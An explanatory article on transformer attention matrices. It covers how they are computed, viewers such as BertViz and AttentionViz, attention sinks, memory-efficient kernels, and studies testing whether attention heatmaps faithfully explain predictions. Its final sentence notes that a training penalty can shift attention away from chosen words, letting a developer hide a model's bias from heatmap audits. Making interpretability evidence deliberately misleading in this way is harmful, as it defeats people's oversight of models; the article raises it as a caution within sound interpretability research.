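# Using attention matrices to view, steer and distil transformers

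## What an attention matrix is and what can be done with it

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually a text, by passing information between its elements. Most current language models are transformers. The step that passes this information is called attention. For each element, the network computes a set of weights over the elements it can take information from. These weights form a table called an attention matrix, with one row for each element receiving information and one column for each element supplying it. Researchers display attention matrices to find out what a model relies on, alter them to change what it does, and train other models to reproduce them.

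### How a model computes the weights

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Most layers have an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part works on each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions.

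The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned parameters. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it computes 144 attention matrices for every input. Each head multiplies a token's residual-stream vector x by three matrices to produce three shorter vectors: a query q = W_Q x, a key k = W_K x and a value v = W_V x. The query of one token and the key of another together determine how much the first token reads from the second, and the second token's value is what the first receives.

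The formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. Stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, and let d be the length of a query. Then

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), and the head's output is AV.

Each entry of QKᵀ / √d is an attention score, the dot product of one query and one key divided by √d. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for that row, so the attention weights in each row are positive and sum to one. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. If the d components of the queries and keys were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d. Without this division, a typical score at d = 64 would be about 8 in size, and since e⁸ is nearly 3,000, one token would often get almost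 all the weight in its row. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that training stalls in this case because the gradients become tiny.

A model that generates text from left to right also needs a causal mask, which stops each token from attending to later tokens. The mask sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights are exactly zero. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row is always 1 followed by zeros.

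In a three-token input, the third token can attend to all three positions. Suppose a head gives those positions the scores 2, 1 and 0, and each value vector has only two numbers.

| Token read | Score | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value | Size of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.665 | (0.1, 0) | (0.067, 0) | 0.067 |
| Second | 1 | 0.245 | (1, 0) | (0.245, 0) | 0.245 |
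| Third | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.090) | 0.090 |

The head's output is the sum of the tokens' contributions, about (0.311, 0.090). The first token has two thirds of the weight but contributes least because its value vector is short. Later sections reuse these numbers.

In real models too, a token can receive a high attention weight and contribute little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention Is Not Only a Weight*, ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, a 2018 Google model in which tokens attend in both directions. They measured each weight and the length of the vector it multiplies. On the separator tokens that BERT places after each passage, high weights tended to go with short vectors (rank correlation −0.69). On ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06. The gap between weight and contribution is therefore widest on the tokens known as attention sinks, which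 collect much weight and pass on little. Weights can also mislead on ordinary words, because frequent words had shorter vectors than rare ones and the weights alone did not show this.

### Two circuits in one head

The example separates two things that a head does. Elhage and colleagues call them the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines where the head reads. For reading token i and token j, the unscaled score is

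xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ,

so queries and keys matter only through the product of their two matrices. The OV circuit determines what the head copies. After the weighted sum, an output matrix W_O carries the result back to the full width of the residual stream, and token j adds

Aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ

to position i. An attention matrix records what the QK circuit did on one input. It holds no information about the OV circuit. (The table above left W_O out, which amounts to assuming that it preserves lengths. Kobayashi and colleagues included it in their measurements.)

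For a given attention weight, what token j contributes does not depend on which token attends to it. In small models with a single attention layer, Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend back to "keep" and raise the probability of a fitting next word, as in "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". A head that does both must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because its QK circuit can attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", but its OV circuit raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" in either case.

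The split also justifies studying each half separately. Elhage and colleagues describe running a model once to record every attention matrix, then again with those matrices frozen. In the second run, the output of their models is a linear function of the input tokens, which makes each token's share of the output easy to compute. But these models had at most two layers and no feed-forward parts. In a full-size transformer, the feed-forward parts stay non-linear even when the attention is frozen, so each token's share can no longer be computed so simply.

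### What a weight in an upper layer points to

In the first layer, column j of an attention matrix represents only the token at position j. In later layers, the vector at position j can also contain information from other tokens. In the example, the vector at the third position contains information from all three tokens after the head has run. If a head in the next layer puts a weight of 0.9 on the third position, the token attending to it receives that mixture, so a visualization that draws a line between the two words misrepresents the information passed. Earlier layers also affect the next attention matrix itself, because its queries and keys are computed from vectors that earlier heads have changed.

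*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) estimates the mixing in BERT from gradients, which measure how strongly each input token affects each later vector. After the first layer, the median share of a position's own token was only 30.6%, and it fell further with depth. That token usually remained the largest single contributor, and the rest came mostly from its neighbours. Brunner and colleagues could also recover the original token from the later vector in most cases, though less reliably near the top layers. Reading position j as "the word at j" is therefore an approximation that gets worse layer by layer. It is least accurate for methods that add up the weights on a position over all layers, because they treat the position as holding the same thing throughout.

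### Three uses and what each assumes

The oldest use of an attention matrix is to read it. Vaswani and colleagues printed attention maps in their appendix and suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models". Someone who reads a heatmap this way assumes that the output depended on the tokens with large weights. Two facts count against that assumption: a token with a large weight can have a short value vector, and a position can mix information from several tokens. A result about the weights themselves also counts against it.

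Brunner and colleagues proved that a head's output does not fix its weights once the number of tokens exceeds the number of entries in each value vector by more than one. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so this applies to inputs of 66 tokens or more. Some value vectors are then combinations of others, and weight can shift among them without changing the output. If the example had a fourth token with value vector (0.55, 0), halfway between the first two, the weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 would give exactly the same output as 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The proof is limited because the model did compute one particular set of weights, and its queries and keys might never produce the alternatives. It does show that two quite different heatmaps can belong to the same output.

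*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides a standard vocabulary for these worries. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that looks sensible but has nothing to do with how the model reached that prediction.

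Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility. Helping users make better decisions is also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust it, even though the highlights had no connection with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that treating a heatmap as faithful assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. They argue for judging faithfulness by degree, because nearly every method will fail a strict yes-or-no standard on some input. Researchers have disputed since 2019 how far attention heatmaps meet even this looser standard. In *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention mechanisms, Singh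 (2026) still warns against treating visible weights as a causal explanation.

Editing the matrix means changing scores or weights while the model runs. This assumes that the output will move in a predictable direction and that the model will keep working with attention patterns it did not produce, but not that the original weights explain anything. Editors usually change the scores. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, part of the documentation for the Transformers software library, describes masks that the library adds to the scores before the softmax. Adding 0 leaves a position unchanged, and adding minus infinity removes it. Other finite values raise or lower a token's weight. Adding 1 to the third score in the example raises that token's weight from 0.090 to 0.212 and lowers the other two weights by the same total amount.

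Because the weights must sum to one, editing one weight changes the others. Blocking the first token in the example, which contributed least, raises the other two weights to 0.731 and 0.269 and moves the output from (0.311, 0.090) to (0.731, 0.269), a change of size 0.456. Blocking the second token changes the output by 0.225, and blocking the third changes it by 0.095. The first token ranks last by size of contribution but first by the effect of removing it, because it was taking weight that would otherwise go to tokens with longer value vectors. There are therefore at least two defensible measures of how much a token mattered here, and the independence that Jacovi and Goldberg describe fails inside a single head.

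The third use is distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model that is already trained. Ordinary distillation compares the models' outputs, and attention distillation adds a penalty for the distance between their attention matrices. This doesn't require anyone to be able to interpret the matrices, but it does assume that the teacher's attention pattern is worth learning, that the two models' heads can be sensibly paired, and that the student will use the information it attends to in a similar way. The penalty cannot enforce the last condition. If a student has the teacher's exact attention weights from the example but the value vector (1, 0) for the first token, its head outputs (0.910, 0.090) where the teacher's outputs (0.311, 0.090). The attention penalty is zero even though the first number is almost three times the teacher's.

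### Memory, fast kernels and closed models

An attention matrix has one entry for every pair of tokens, so it grows with the square of the input length. For 8,192 tokens that is about 67 million entries, or 134 megabytes at 2 bytes each. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads computes 1,024 such matrices. Storing them all takes about 137 gigabytes, more than the 40 to 80 gigabytes of main memory on an A100, a common data-centre processor in 2022. A causal mask makes almost half the entries zero, but a program that stores the full matrix still uses the same amount of memory.

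A model doesn't need to keep the matrices to produce text, and modern software avoids storing them. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) found in *FlashAttention* that standard attention spends much of its time moving the matrix in and out of the processor's main memory. Their program loads queries, keys and values in blocks into the small, fast memory on the chip, computes the scores for one block there, updates the output and discards the scores. For each row, it keeps only the highest score so far and a running total of the exponentials.

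The example shows why that is enough. Let the first two tokens form one block. With the highest score, 2, subtracted from each score, their exponentials are 1 and 0.368, which add up to 1.368, and the output so far is (0.342, 0). The third token then adds 0.135, bringing the total to 1.503. The program multiplies the old output by 1.368/1.503 to get (0.311, 0), then adds the third value vector times 0.135/1.503 to get (0.311, 0.090). This result is exact, even though the program never created the full row of weights.

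On a GPT-2 model with inputs of 1,024 tokens, Dao and colleagues cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, although their program did more arithmetic. The extra memory the program needs grows only in proportion to the input length, but the arithmetic still grows with the square of that length. This is also true of the arithmetic in *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026), a version written for Nvidia's Blackwell processors. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026), a draft from September 2026, reports an average gain in throughput of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4.

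Viewing the full matrix means giving up some of this speed. In the Transformers library, the basic implementation builds the full matrix, while the optimised ones rearrange the computation to avoid building it. If only part of the matrix is needed, that part can be computed from the queries and keys. For example, the last token's row takes 17 megabytes across all 1,024 heads of the model above. Editing attention sometimes takes less memory than displaying it, because changed scores can enter the computation without the weights being stored. Hugging Face lists an optimised implementation that accepts a mask for changing the scores, but the same mask applies to every head, so editing a single head requires a custom attention function.

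All of this requires the model's weights. People who use a closed model through a website or API receive its text and at most some token probabilities, never its queries and keys. Researchers outside the companies that own such models can therefore work on attention matrices only in models with public weights.

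## Viewing the heads of BERT and GPT-2

BertViz is an open-source program that draws a transformer's attention matrices. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presented it with examples from BERT and GPT-2. BertViz extends an earlier viewer by Llion Jones, which superimposed the heads of one layer. Both tools have to handle many matrices, because the large version of BERT has 24 layers of 16 heads and so produces 384 matrices for each input. BertViz lets the user view single heads, all heads together, or the numbers inside the queries and keys.

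### The three views of BertViz

The head view shows the input in two columns and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. Heavier lines represent larger weights, and each head has its own colour. The view makes some patterns easy to see. One GPT-2 head links each word to the word before it, another spreads its weight almost evenly over the earlier words, and others pick out list items or acronyms.

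Vig used this view to look for bias. He gave GPT-2 two prompts in which a doctor asks a nurse a question and the next sentence begins with "She" or "He". The model continued "She" with a reply, as if the nurse were speaking, and "He" with a question put to "her", as if the doctor were speaking. In one head that seemed to link pronouns to people, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor". The bias is already visible in the generated text, and the attention map adds a possible location for its source. Vig didn't alter the head to see whether the continuations changed, and one pair of prompts is a small sample.

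The model view shows every head as a thumbnail, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. Vig's example is paraphrase detection, which means deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Heads that connect words across the two sentences produce a cross-hatched thumbnail, so the user can find them quickly and enlarge them. In a companion paper, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019), Vig applied the same grid to GPT-2 and noticed that many heads put all their attention on the first token. Vig suspected that this happens when the input lacks whatever the head responds to, and suggested giving models a dedicated null position for such attention.

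The neuron view shows how the scores are computed. For one reading token, it displays the 64 numbers of the query, the 64 numbers of each key, and their position-by-position products, which sum to the unscaled score. Vig examined a GPT-2 head whose weights fade with distance. Its queries were nearly identical for every token except the first, so the fading could hardly depend on the text, and a few of the 64 positions seemed to account for most of it. Vig proposed altering those positions to change how far back the head reads, perhaps further for a scientific text than for a children's story. This is the most testable of the three examples because Vig predicted what an edit would do, but he left the edit for others to try. None of the views shows the value vectors, so BertViz covers the QK circuit but not the OV circuit.

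### Heads that track grammar

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) counted how often attention heads matched grammatical relations, rather than relying on impressions. It studied the 144 heads of the smaller BERT on a standard collection of Wall Street Journal sentences, annotated to show which word each word depends on. For example, a determiner such as "the" depends on its noun, and a direct object depends on its verb. For each head and word, the researchers took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction, ignoring BERT's special tokens. This test required no additional training.

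Many grammatical relations connect neighbouring words, so a head could score well by always attending to the word a fixed number of places away. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with the best rule of this kind.

| Relation | Best head (layer, head) | Accuracy | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 8, 11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and verb | 8, 10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
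| Passive auxiliary and verb | 4, 10 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Preposition and its object | 9, 6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun used as modifier and main noun | 4, 10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject and verb | 8, 2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | 7, 6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The baselines in the last column affect how to interpret several of these figures. The 70.4% accuracy on noun modifiers is little evidence of grammatical knowledge by itself, since guessing the next word gets 70.2%. But the same head doubles the baseline on passive auxiliaries, so it can't simply be attending to the next word. No head comes close to handling grammar as a whole.

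*Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) encountered the same problem with GPT-2. It measured how much of each head's attention weight connects grammatically related tokens. The top-scoring head, with 42%, also had the attention that varied least from text to text. This head attends to the previous token, which is grammatically related 42% of the time in the paper's Wikipedia sample. Judged by the first measurement alone, it would have seemed to be the best syntax head in the model.

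Clark and colleagues also tested BERT's heads on coreference, the linking of expressions that refer to the same thing. One head attended most to a correct earlier mention in 65% of cases. Picking the nearest mention was right 27% of the time, and a simple rule-based system reached 69%. Clark and colleagues then trained a small classifier to find which word each word depends on grammatically, using the attention weights of all 144 heads and vectors representing the words. It was right for 77% of words. A classifier given only the word vectors and the distances between words reached 58%. The attention classifier reached only 30% when most of BERT's parameters were random. The trained model's attention matrices therefore contain grammatical information that word identity and distance don't supply.

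Whether BERT uses that information is a separate question. Clark and colleagues wanted to know what the model had learned, and they count a syntactic head as a finding even if a later task doesn't use it. Their accuracies measure how one English model from 2018 handled newspaper text, not what heads in current language models do.

### Attention that goes to separators

The largest pattern in BERT was attention to the separator tokens, which had little to do with grammar. In layers 6 to 10, these tokens received more than half of all attention. A typical input had 128 tokens, two of them separators, so an even spread would have given the separators 1/64 of the attention.

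Clark and colleagues considered two explanations for attention to separators. The first is that a separator gathers a summary of its paragraph for other heads to use. Separators should then attend widely across the paragraph, but more than 90% of their attention went to themselves and each other. The second is that a head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply, which they call a no-op. The direct-object head fits this explanation, since nouns attend to their verbs and most other words attend to the separator. Clark and colleagues also computed gradients, which estimate how much BERT's prediction error would change if an attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 upwards, the gradients for attention to separators were very small.

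Kobayashi and colleagues found that separators have short value vectors, which explains how so much attention weight on them could have so little effect. They therefore proposed judging a token by the length of α f(x), where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the value vector after multiplication by the output matrix, instead of by α alone. By this measure, the separators, the punctuation marks and the special token that opens each input all contributed little.

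In the three-token example, the tokens have 67%, 24% and 9% of the total weight, but 17%, 61% and 22% of the total weighted length. Switching a heatmap from weights to weighted lengths would therefore move the strongest highlight from the first token to the second.

The same formula also explains the small gradients. Changing one weight slightly while holding the others fixed changes the head's output by that amount times f(x). A short f(x) therefore tends to give a small gradient, so the two findings about separators are less independent than they look.

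Kobayashi and colleagues also tested their measure against known answers. They trained a German-to-English translation model and used its attention to guess which German word corresponds to each English word. In the best layer, using lengths instead of weights cut the error rate from 29.8% to 25.0%. Two dedicated alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. Averaged over all layers, the error rate with lengths was still 60.4%, so the correction doesn't make every layer's map readable.

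Length also doesn't capture direction. If the first token's value vector were (−0.1, 0), its contribution would have the same length but would partly cancel the second token's. The model may also still need a token whose weighted length is small, as blocking the first token in the example showed, and this mattered a great deal in later models.

### The first token in later models

GPT-2 has no separators between paragraphs to absorb spare attention, and its heads put it on the first token instead. Vig and Belinkov found that this token received 57% of attention on average, and over 97% in some heads. They treated this attention as uninformative and left it out of their analysis.

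*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) gave the phenomenon its present name in work on long conversations. A model that generates text keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, and this store grows with the conversation. A simple way to limit it is to keep only the most recent ones. Xiao and colleagues tried this on a book with Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, keeping 1,024 tokens. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the position of these tokens mattered far more than their content.

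A sink can add almost nothing to the output itself while determining how much everything else adds. Removing it raises all the other weights in the row, just as blocking the first token did in the three-token example. The damage from losing a sink varies between models. In a similar test, Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from 12.12 to 17.90.

Sinks are very common. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that about 80% of heads in Llama 3.1 405B give the first token an average weight above 0.3. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports sinks in image models as well, where they fall on background patches. The survey calls a token a sink only if its weight is both large and out of proportion to what the token contributes.

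### Why sinks form

Xiao and colleagues attribute the attention on first tokens to the softmax. Weights must sum to one, so a head with no relevant tokens to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere, and the first tokens are suited to this because every later token can attend to them. To test this explanation, they trained small, 160-million-parameter models. In a model trained with a learned placeholder at the start of every text, keeping that one token was enough for a perplexity of 18.01. Another model used a modified softmax that adds 1 to the denominator, which lets the weights sum to less than one and so allows a head to attend to nothing. That model still depended on several initial tokens, with a perplexity of 19.90 when one was kept and 18.01 when four were.

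A more recent remedy is a gate, which multiplies the head's output by a learned factor computed from the input. The gate can bring the output close to zero whatever the attention weights are. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes such gates as removing the need for a sink, and Su and colleagues list them among the main ways to reduce sinks. Gating supports the no-op account more directly than the modified softmax does.

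Barbero and colleagues ask what a model gains from having so many idle heads. Each attention layer mixes information between positions, and repeated mixing can make the vectors at different positions nearly alike. They prove an upper bound on how much a small change to one token can affect another token's final vector. To compute the bound, they multiply the attention weights along each path through the layers and add up the products. Three steps with weights of 0.3 give a product of 0.027, and halving each weight reduces it to about 0.003. When a head places more weight on a sink, less is left for these paths, so the change spreads less.

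Their experiments on Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, fit this. When they replaced a word such as "greatest" with "best", the change spread much further through the model if they had removed the start token. Removing a token that normally receives so much attention also disturbs the model in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect. Their theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and they found both. One Gemma head illustrates the mechanism. It concentrates its attention on the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and on the start token otherwise. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token has the shortest.

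None of this explains how a network comes to single out the first token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points to the causal mask, which lets every later token attend to the first but lets the first attend only to itself. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, trace the effects of this kind of asymmetry. Attention averages value vectors, which tends to reduce their variance. The first token has nothing to average with, so its vector stands out. A few neurons in the feed-forward layers then enlarge the difference, and later heads form a sink at the first token. Li and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the attention mask and, separately, by raising the variance of chosen tokens. Both changes produced sinks at the positions they chose. This is much better evidence than finding sinks and unusual neurons in the same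 place, and it is compatible with Barbero and colleagues' account of why training would preserve the sink.

Researchers still disagree about whether sinks are empty. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* notes a rival reading in which the model stores information in the sink to collect later. *BOS Summary* (2026), which concerns models that process images and text, cites recent work arguing that the sink carries global information that shapes the output. Under a causal mask, the first token can't gather information from later tokens. If it is a fixed start marker, its vector is therefore the same for every prompt, so it could supply a constant but not store a summary of the prompt. Sinks later in the sequence, such as image patches, could store one, and for them the question seems open.

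### Many inputs in one picture

BertViz shows one input at a time, so a user who notices a pattern has to try more inputs to find out whether it persists. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows many inputs together. For each head, it plots the query and key vectors from 200 sentences, about 10,000 points, in one space. Standard projection methods reduce each 64-number vector to two or three coordinates.

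The plot is useful only if a query lies close to the keys it gives high scores. Yeh and colleagues make distance match the scores better with two adjustments that leave every attention weight unchanged. First, they add the same vector to all keys, which shifts all the scores in a row by the same amount. In the three-token example, scores of 5, 4 and 3 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. Second, they multiply all queries by a constant and divide all keys by it, which leaves the dot products unchanged. With both adjustments, the rank correlation between distance and dot product averaged −0.938 across BERT's heads and −0.792 across GPT-2's, so closeness is a good guide to high scores in BERT but a less reliable one in GPT-2.

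The plots of some heads have recognisable shapes. In layer 3 of BERT, several plots form spirals with the tokens in order of position, and in these heads each token attends to the next one. The spiral contains 200 sentences, so the pattern can't be a quirk of one example. In an image model, Yeh and colleagues found one head that arranges patches by hue and another that arranges them by brightness, regardless of where the patches are in the picture.

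AttentionViz also showed that in many early GPT-2 heads, the query vectors are much longer or much shorter than the key vectors. No attention matrix could show this imbalance, because multiplying the queries by a constant and dividing the keys by the same constant leaves the attention weights unchanged. None of the experts whom Yeh and colleagues interviewed could explain the imbalance.

Because AttentionViz plots many sentences together, a neighbouring query and key often come from different sentences, so the model never compared them. Their closeness suggests that they would get a high score if they appeared together, but the attention weight would still depend on the other tokens present. Projecting the vectors to two dimensions also distorts distances. One expert liked the spirals but asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" Like BertViz, AttentionViz also leaves out the value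 vectors.

Yeh and colleagues give a good example of how to test a pattern seen in a viewer. One head in an image model seemed to make each patch attend only to itself. They compared the head's query and key parameters and found a correlation of 0.94, which supports the idea that the two sets had learned nearly the same projection. This explains the pattern but doesn't establish whether the model needs the head. Researchers can use viewers to form such hypotheses, and later viewers such as HeadVis help explain why a head attends where it does. To find out whether a head matters, researchers have to intervene, for instance by removing it and measuring how much the model's performance drops.

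## Testing attention heatmaps as explanations

Readers of a film review coloured by attention weight tend to assume that the darkest words explain the model's prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this assumption in *Attention is not Explanation*. They proposed that if a heatmap is faithful, its weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and substituting very different weights should change the prediction.

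The tests mainly used a bidirectional LSTM, and none of the models were transformers. A bidirectional LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text once in each direction and produces a vector, called a hidden state, for every word. A single attention layer gives each word a weight, and the model classifies the weighted sum of the hidden states. Each text has a single row of attention weights instead of a matrix for every head. This makes the test simpler, but the results can be applied to transformers only with caution.

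### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores. A leave-one-out score is the change in the model's prediction after deleting one word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs in a text that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The ranges below cover the classes in a dataset.

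| Dataset | Attention and gradients | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradients, word-by-word model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Sentiment of sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Diabetes in hospital summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
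| Inference between sentences (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

On film reviews, a τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients put a little over two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. On the sports posts, they barely agreed.

The last column comes from a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Its agreement is much higher on every dataset, so Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network lowers agreement. The hidden state at "waste" can contain information from the whole review, but the heatmap colours only the word "waste". Brunner and colleagues measured the same kind of mixing between words in BERT.

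A low τ doesn't prove that a heatmap is bad. Jain and Wallace concede that gradients and leave-one-out scores aren't ground truth, and that a long text has many unimportant words whose order is mostly noise. But that noise should also weaken the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. The τ between those two was on average more than 0.2 higher than the τ between attention and leave-one-out scores, except on SNLI.

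### Different weights with the same prediction

To test the other condition, Jain and Wallace kept a trained model's hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01, or 0.05 in question answering.

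For one negative review, the model predicted a 0.01 probability that the review was positive, with heavy attention on "waste". The search found weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the prediction at 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. In every dataset, the search found very different weights that barely changed the prediction for many texts. The clearest exception was the diabetes task. The records of patients classified as diabetic contained a few words that strongly indicated diabetes, and moving attention away from those words changed the prediction.

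The arithmetic of a two-class model shows why the search succeeds so often. Let sₜ be the score that the classifier would give to hidden state t alone, and αₜ its attention weight. The prediction depends only on the sum of αₜsₜ, a weighted average of the words' scores. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to an average of about −4.6. If the recurrent network has spread the information that determines the class across all the hidden states, every sₜ is near −4.6 and any weights give about the same prediction. Different weights can also give the same average when the scores vary. With scores of −8, −4.6, −4.6 and −1.2, giving half the weight to each outer word produces the same average as giving half to each inner word. An IMDB review has 179 words on average, and at that length there are 177 independent ways to change the weights while keeping both their sum and the average score fixed.

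Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the attention layer's inputs by their importance to the model's decision. They did not test the importance of the original words. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the decision changed. They used three datasets of reviews and one of questions sorted by topic, with five or ten classes each.

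Some of the models computed attention over words and then over sentences, of which there were often ten or fewer. In the recurrent models of this kind, erasing the sentence with the largest weight left the decision unchanged in at least 84% of texts on every dataset. A text often repeats its evidence, so this alone doesn't show that the ranking by attention weight is wrong. Erasing the top-ranked item usually had more effect than erasing a random one.

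A harder test was to erase items from the top of the ranking down until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. Serrano and Smith compared attention with a ranking by gradients, which estimate the effect of each attention weight on the decision. In every model that mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. The gradient has an advantage here because it estimates almost exactly what the test measures. It also depends on what each item contributes once the model attends to it, which the attention weight leaves out. Norm-weighted attention partly accounts for this contribution too. In models that didn't mix information between words, attention did about as well as gradients or better, in line with the last column of the table above.

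Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, tried to reduce the mixing of words in hidden states. A classification task doesn't require the hidden state at a word to retain information about that word, so the network may discard it. They trained recurrent models to keep it, for example by penalising the distance between each hidden state and its word's input vector, or by having the model predict masked words, as BERT does in training. They concluded that attention can then give faithful interpretations of recurrent models. If so, the 2019 heatmaps were flawed partly because they labelled positions with words that the hidden states there no longer represented.

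### Whether an alternative refutes the original

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. Suppose a review contains both "dull" and "tedious", and either word is enough for a negative verdict. A heatmap that highlights "dull" can correctly show which word the model used, even though attention to "tedious" would have led to the same verdict. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity", meaning that attention offers an explanation but not necessarily the only one.

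They also objected that Jain and Wallace had separated the attention weights from the parameters that compute them, which a model learns together with the rest of its parameters. The search chose new weights for each text separately, and no single model had to produce them all. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce such weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the tasks needed attention by training models that gave every word equal weight. On the two news and sports datasets, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets because a model that doesn't need any particular weights can make the same predictions with different ones, which is no evidence against heatmaps.

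They then trained the same model eight times from different random starting values to see how much attention varies without manipulation. On SST, the weights stayed similar. On diabetes records with a negative label, they varied widely, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found there look less remarkable. But if retraining changes a heatmap, it describes one trained model rather than the task.

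In their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the search with a complete second model, an adversary trained to match the first model's predictions while using different attention weights. Such adversaries existed, but their weights differed less from the originals than those from the text-by-text search. To test whether attention weights were useful outside the model that produced them, Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed them on a simple classifier that sees each word without its neighbours. The table gives F1 scores.

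| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple classifier, equal weights | Simple classifier, LSTM's weights | Simple classifier, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped the simple classifier on all four datasets, so they carry information about which words matter. On SST and IMDB, the adversary's weights were much worse than equal weights. The adversary could presumably attend to uninformative words because its recurrent network had moved information to those positions, which the simple classifier can't do. On anemia, however, the adversary's weights worked as well as the originals, so the test gives no reason to prefer the original heatmap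 there.

Tutek and Šnajder also ran the adversary experiment and found it hard to interpret. An adversary trained to copy another model's predictions, including its mistakes, tends to use the same patterns in the data and so arrive at similar attention. If its attention differs, nobody can tell whether the new heatmap is misleading or another good explanation without knowing which explanations are good for that text. They also cite Pruthi and colleagues, who added a training penalty that moved attention away from chosen words while the model stayed accurate. A developer could use such a penalty to hide a model's bias from people who check its heatmaps.

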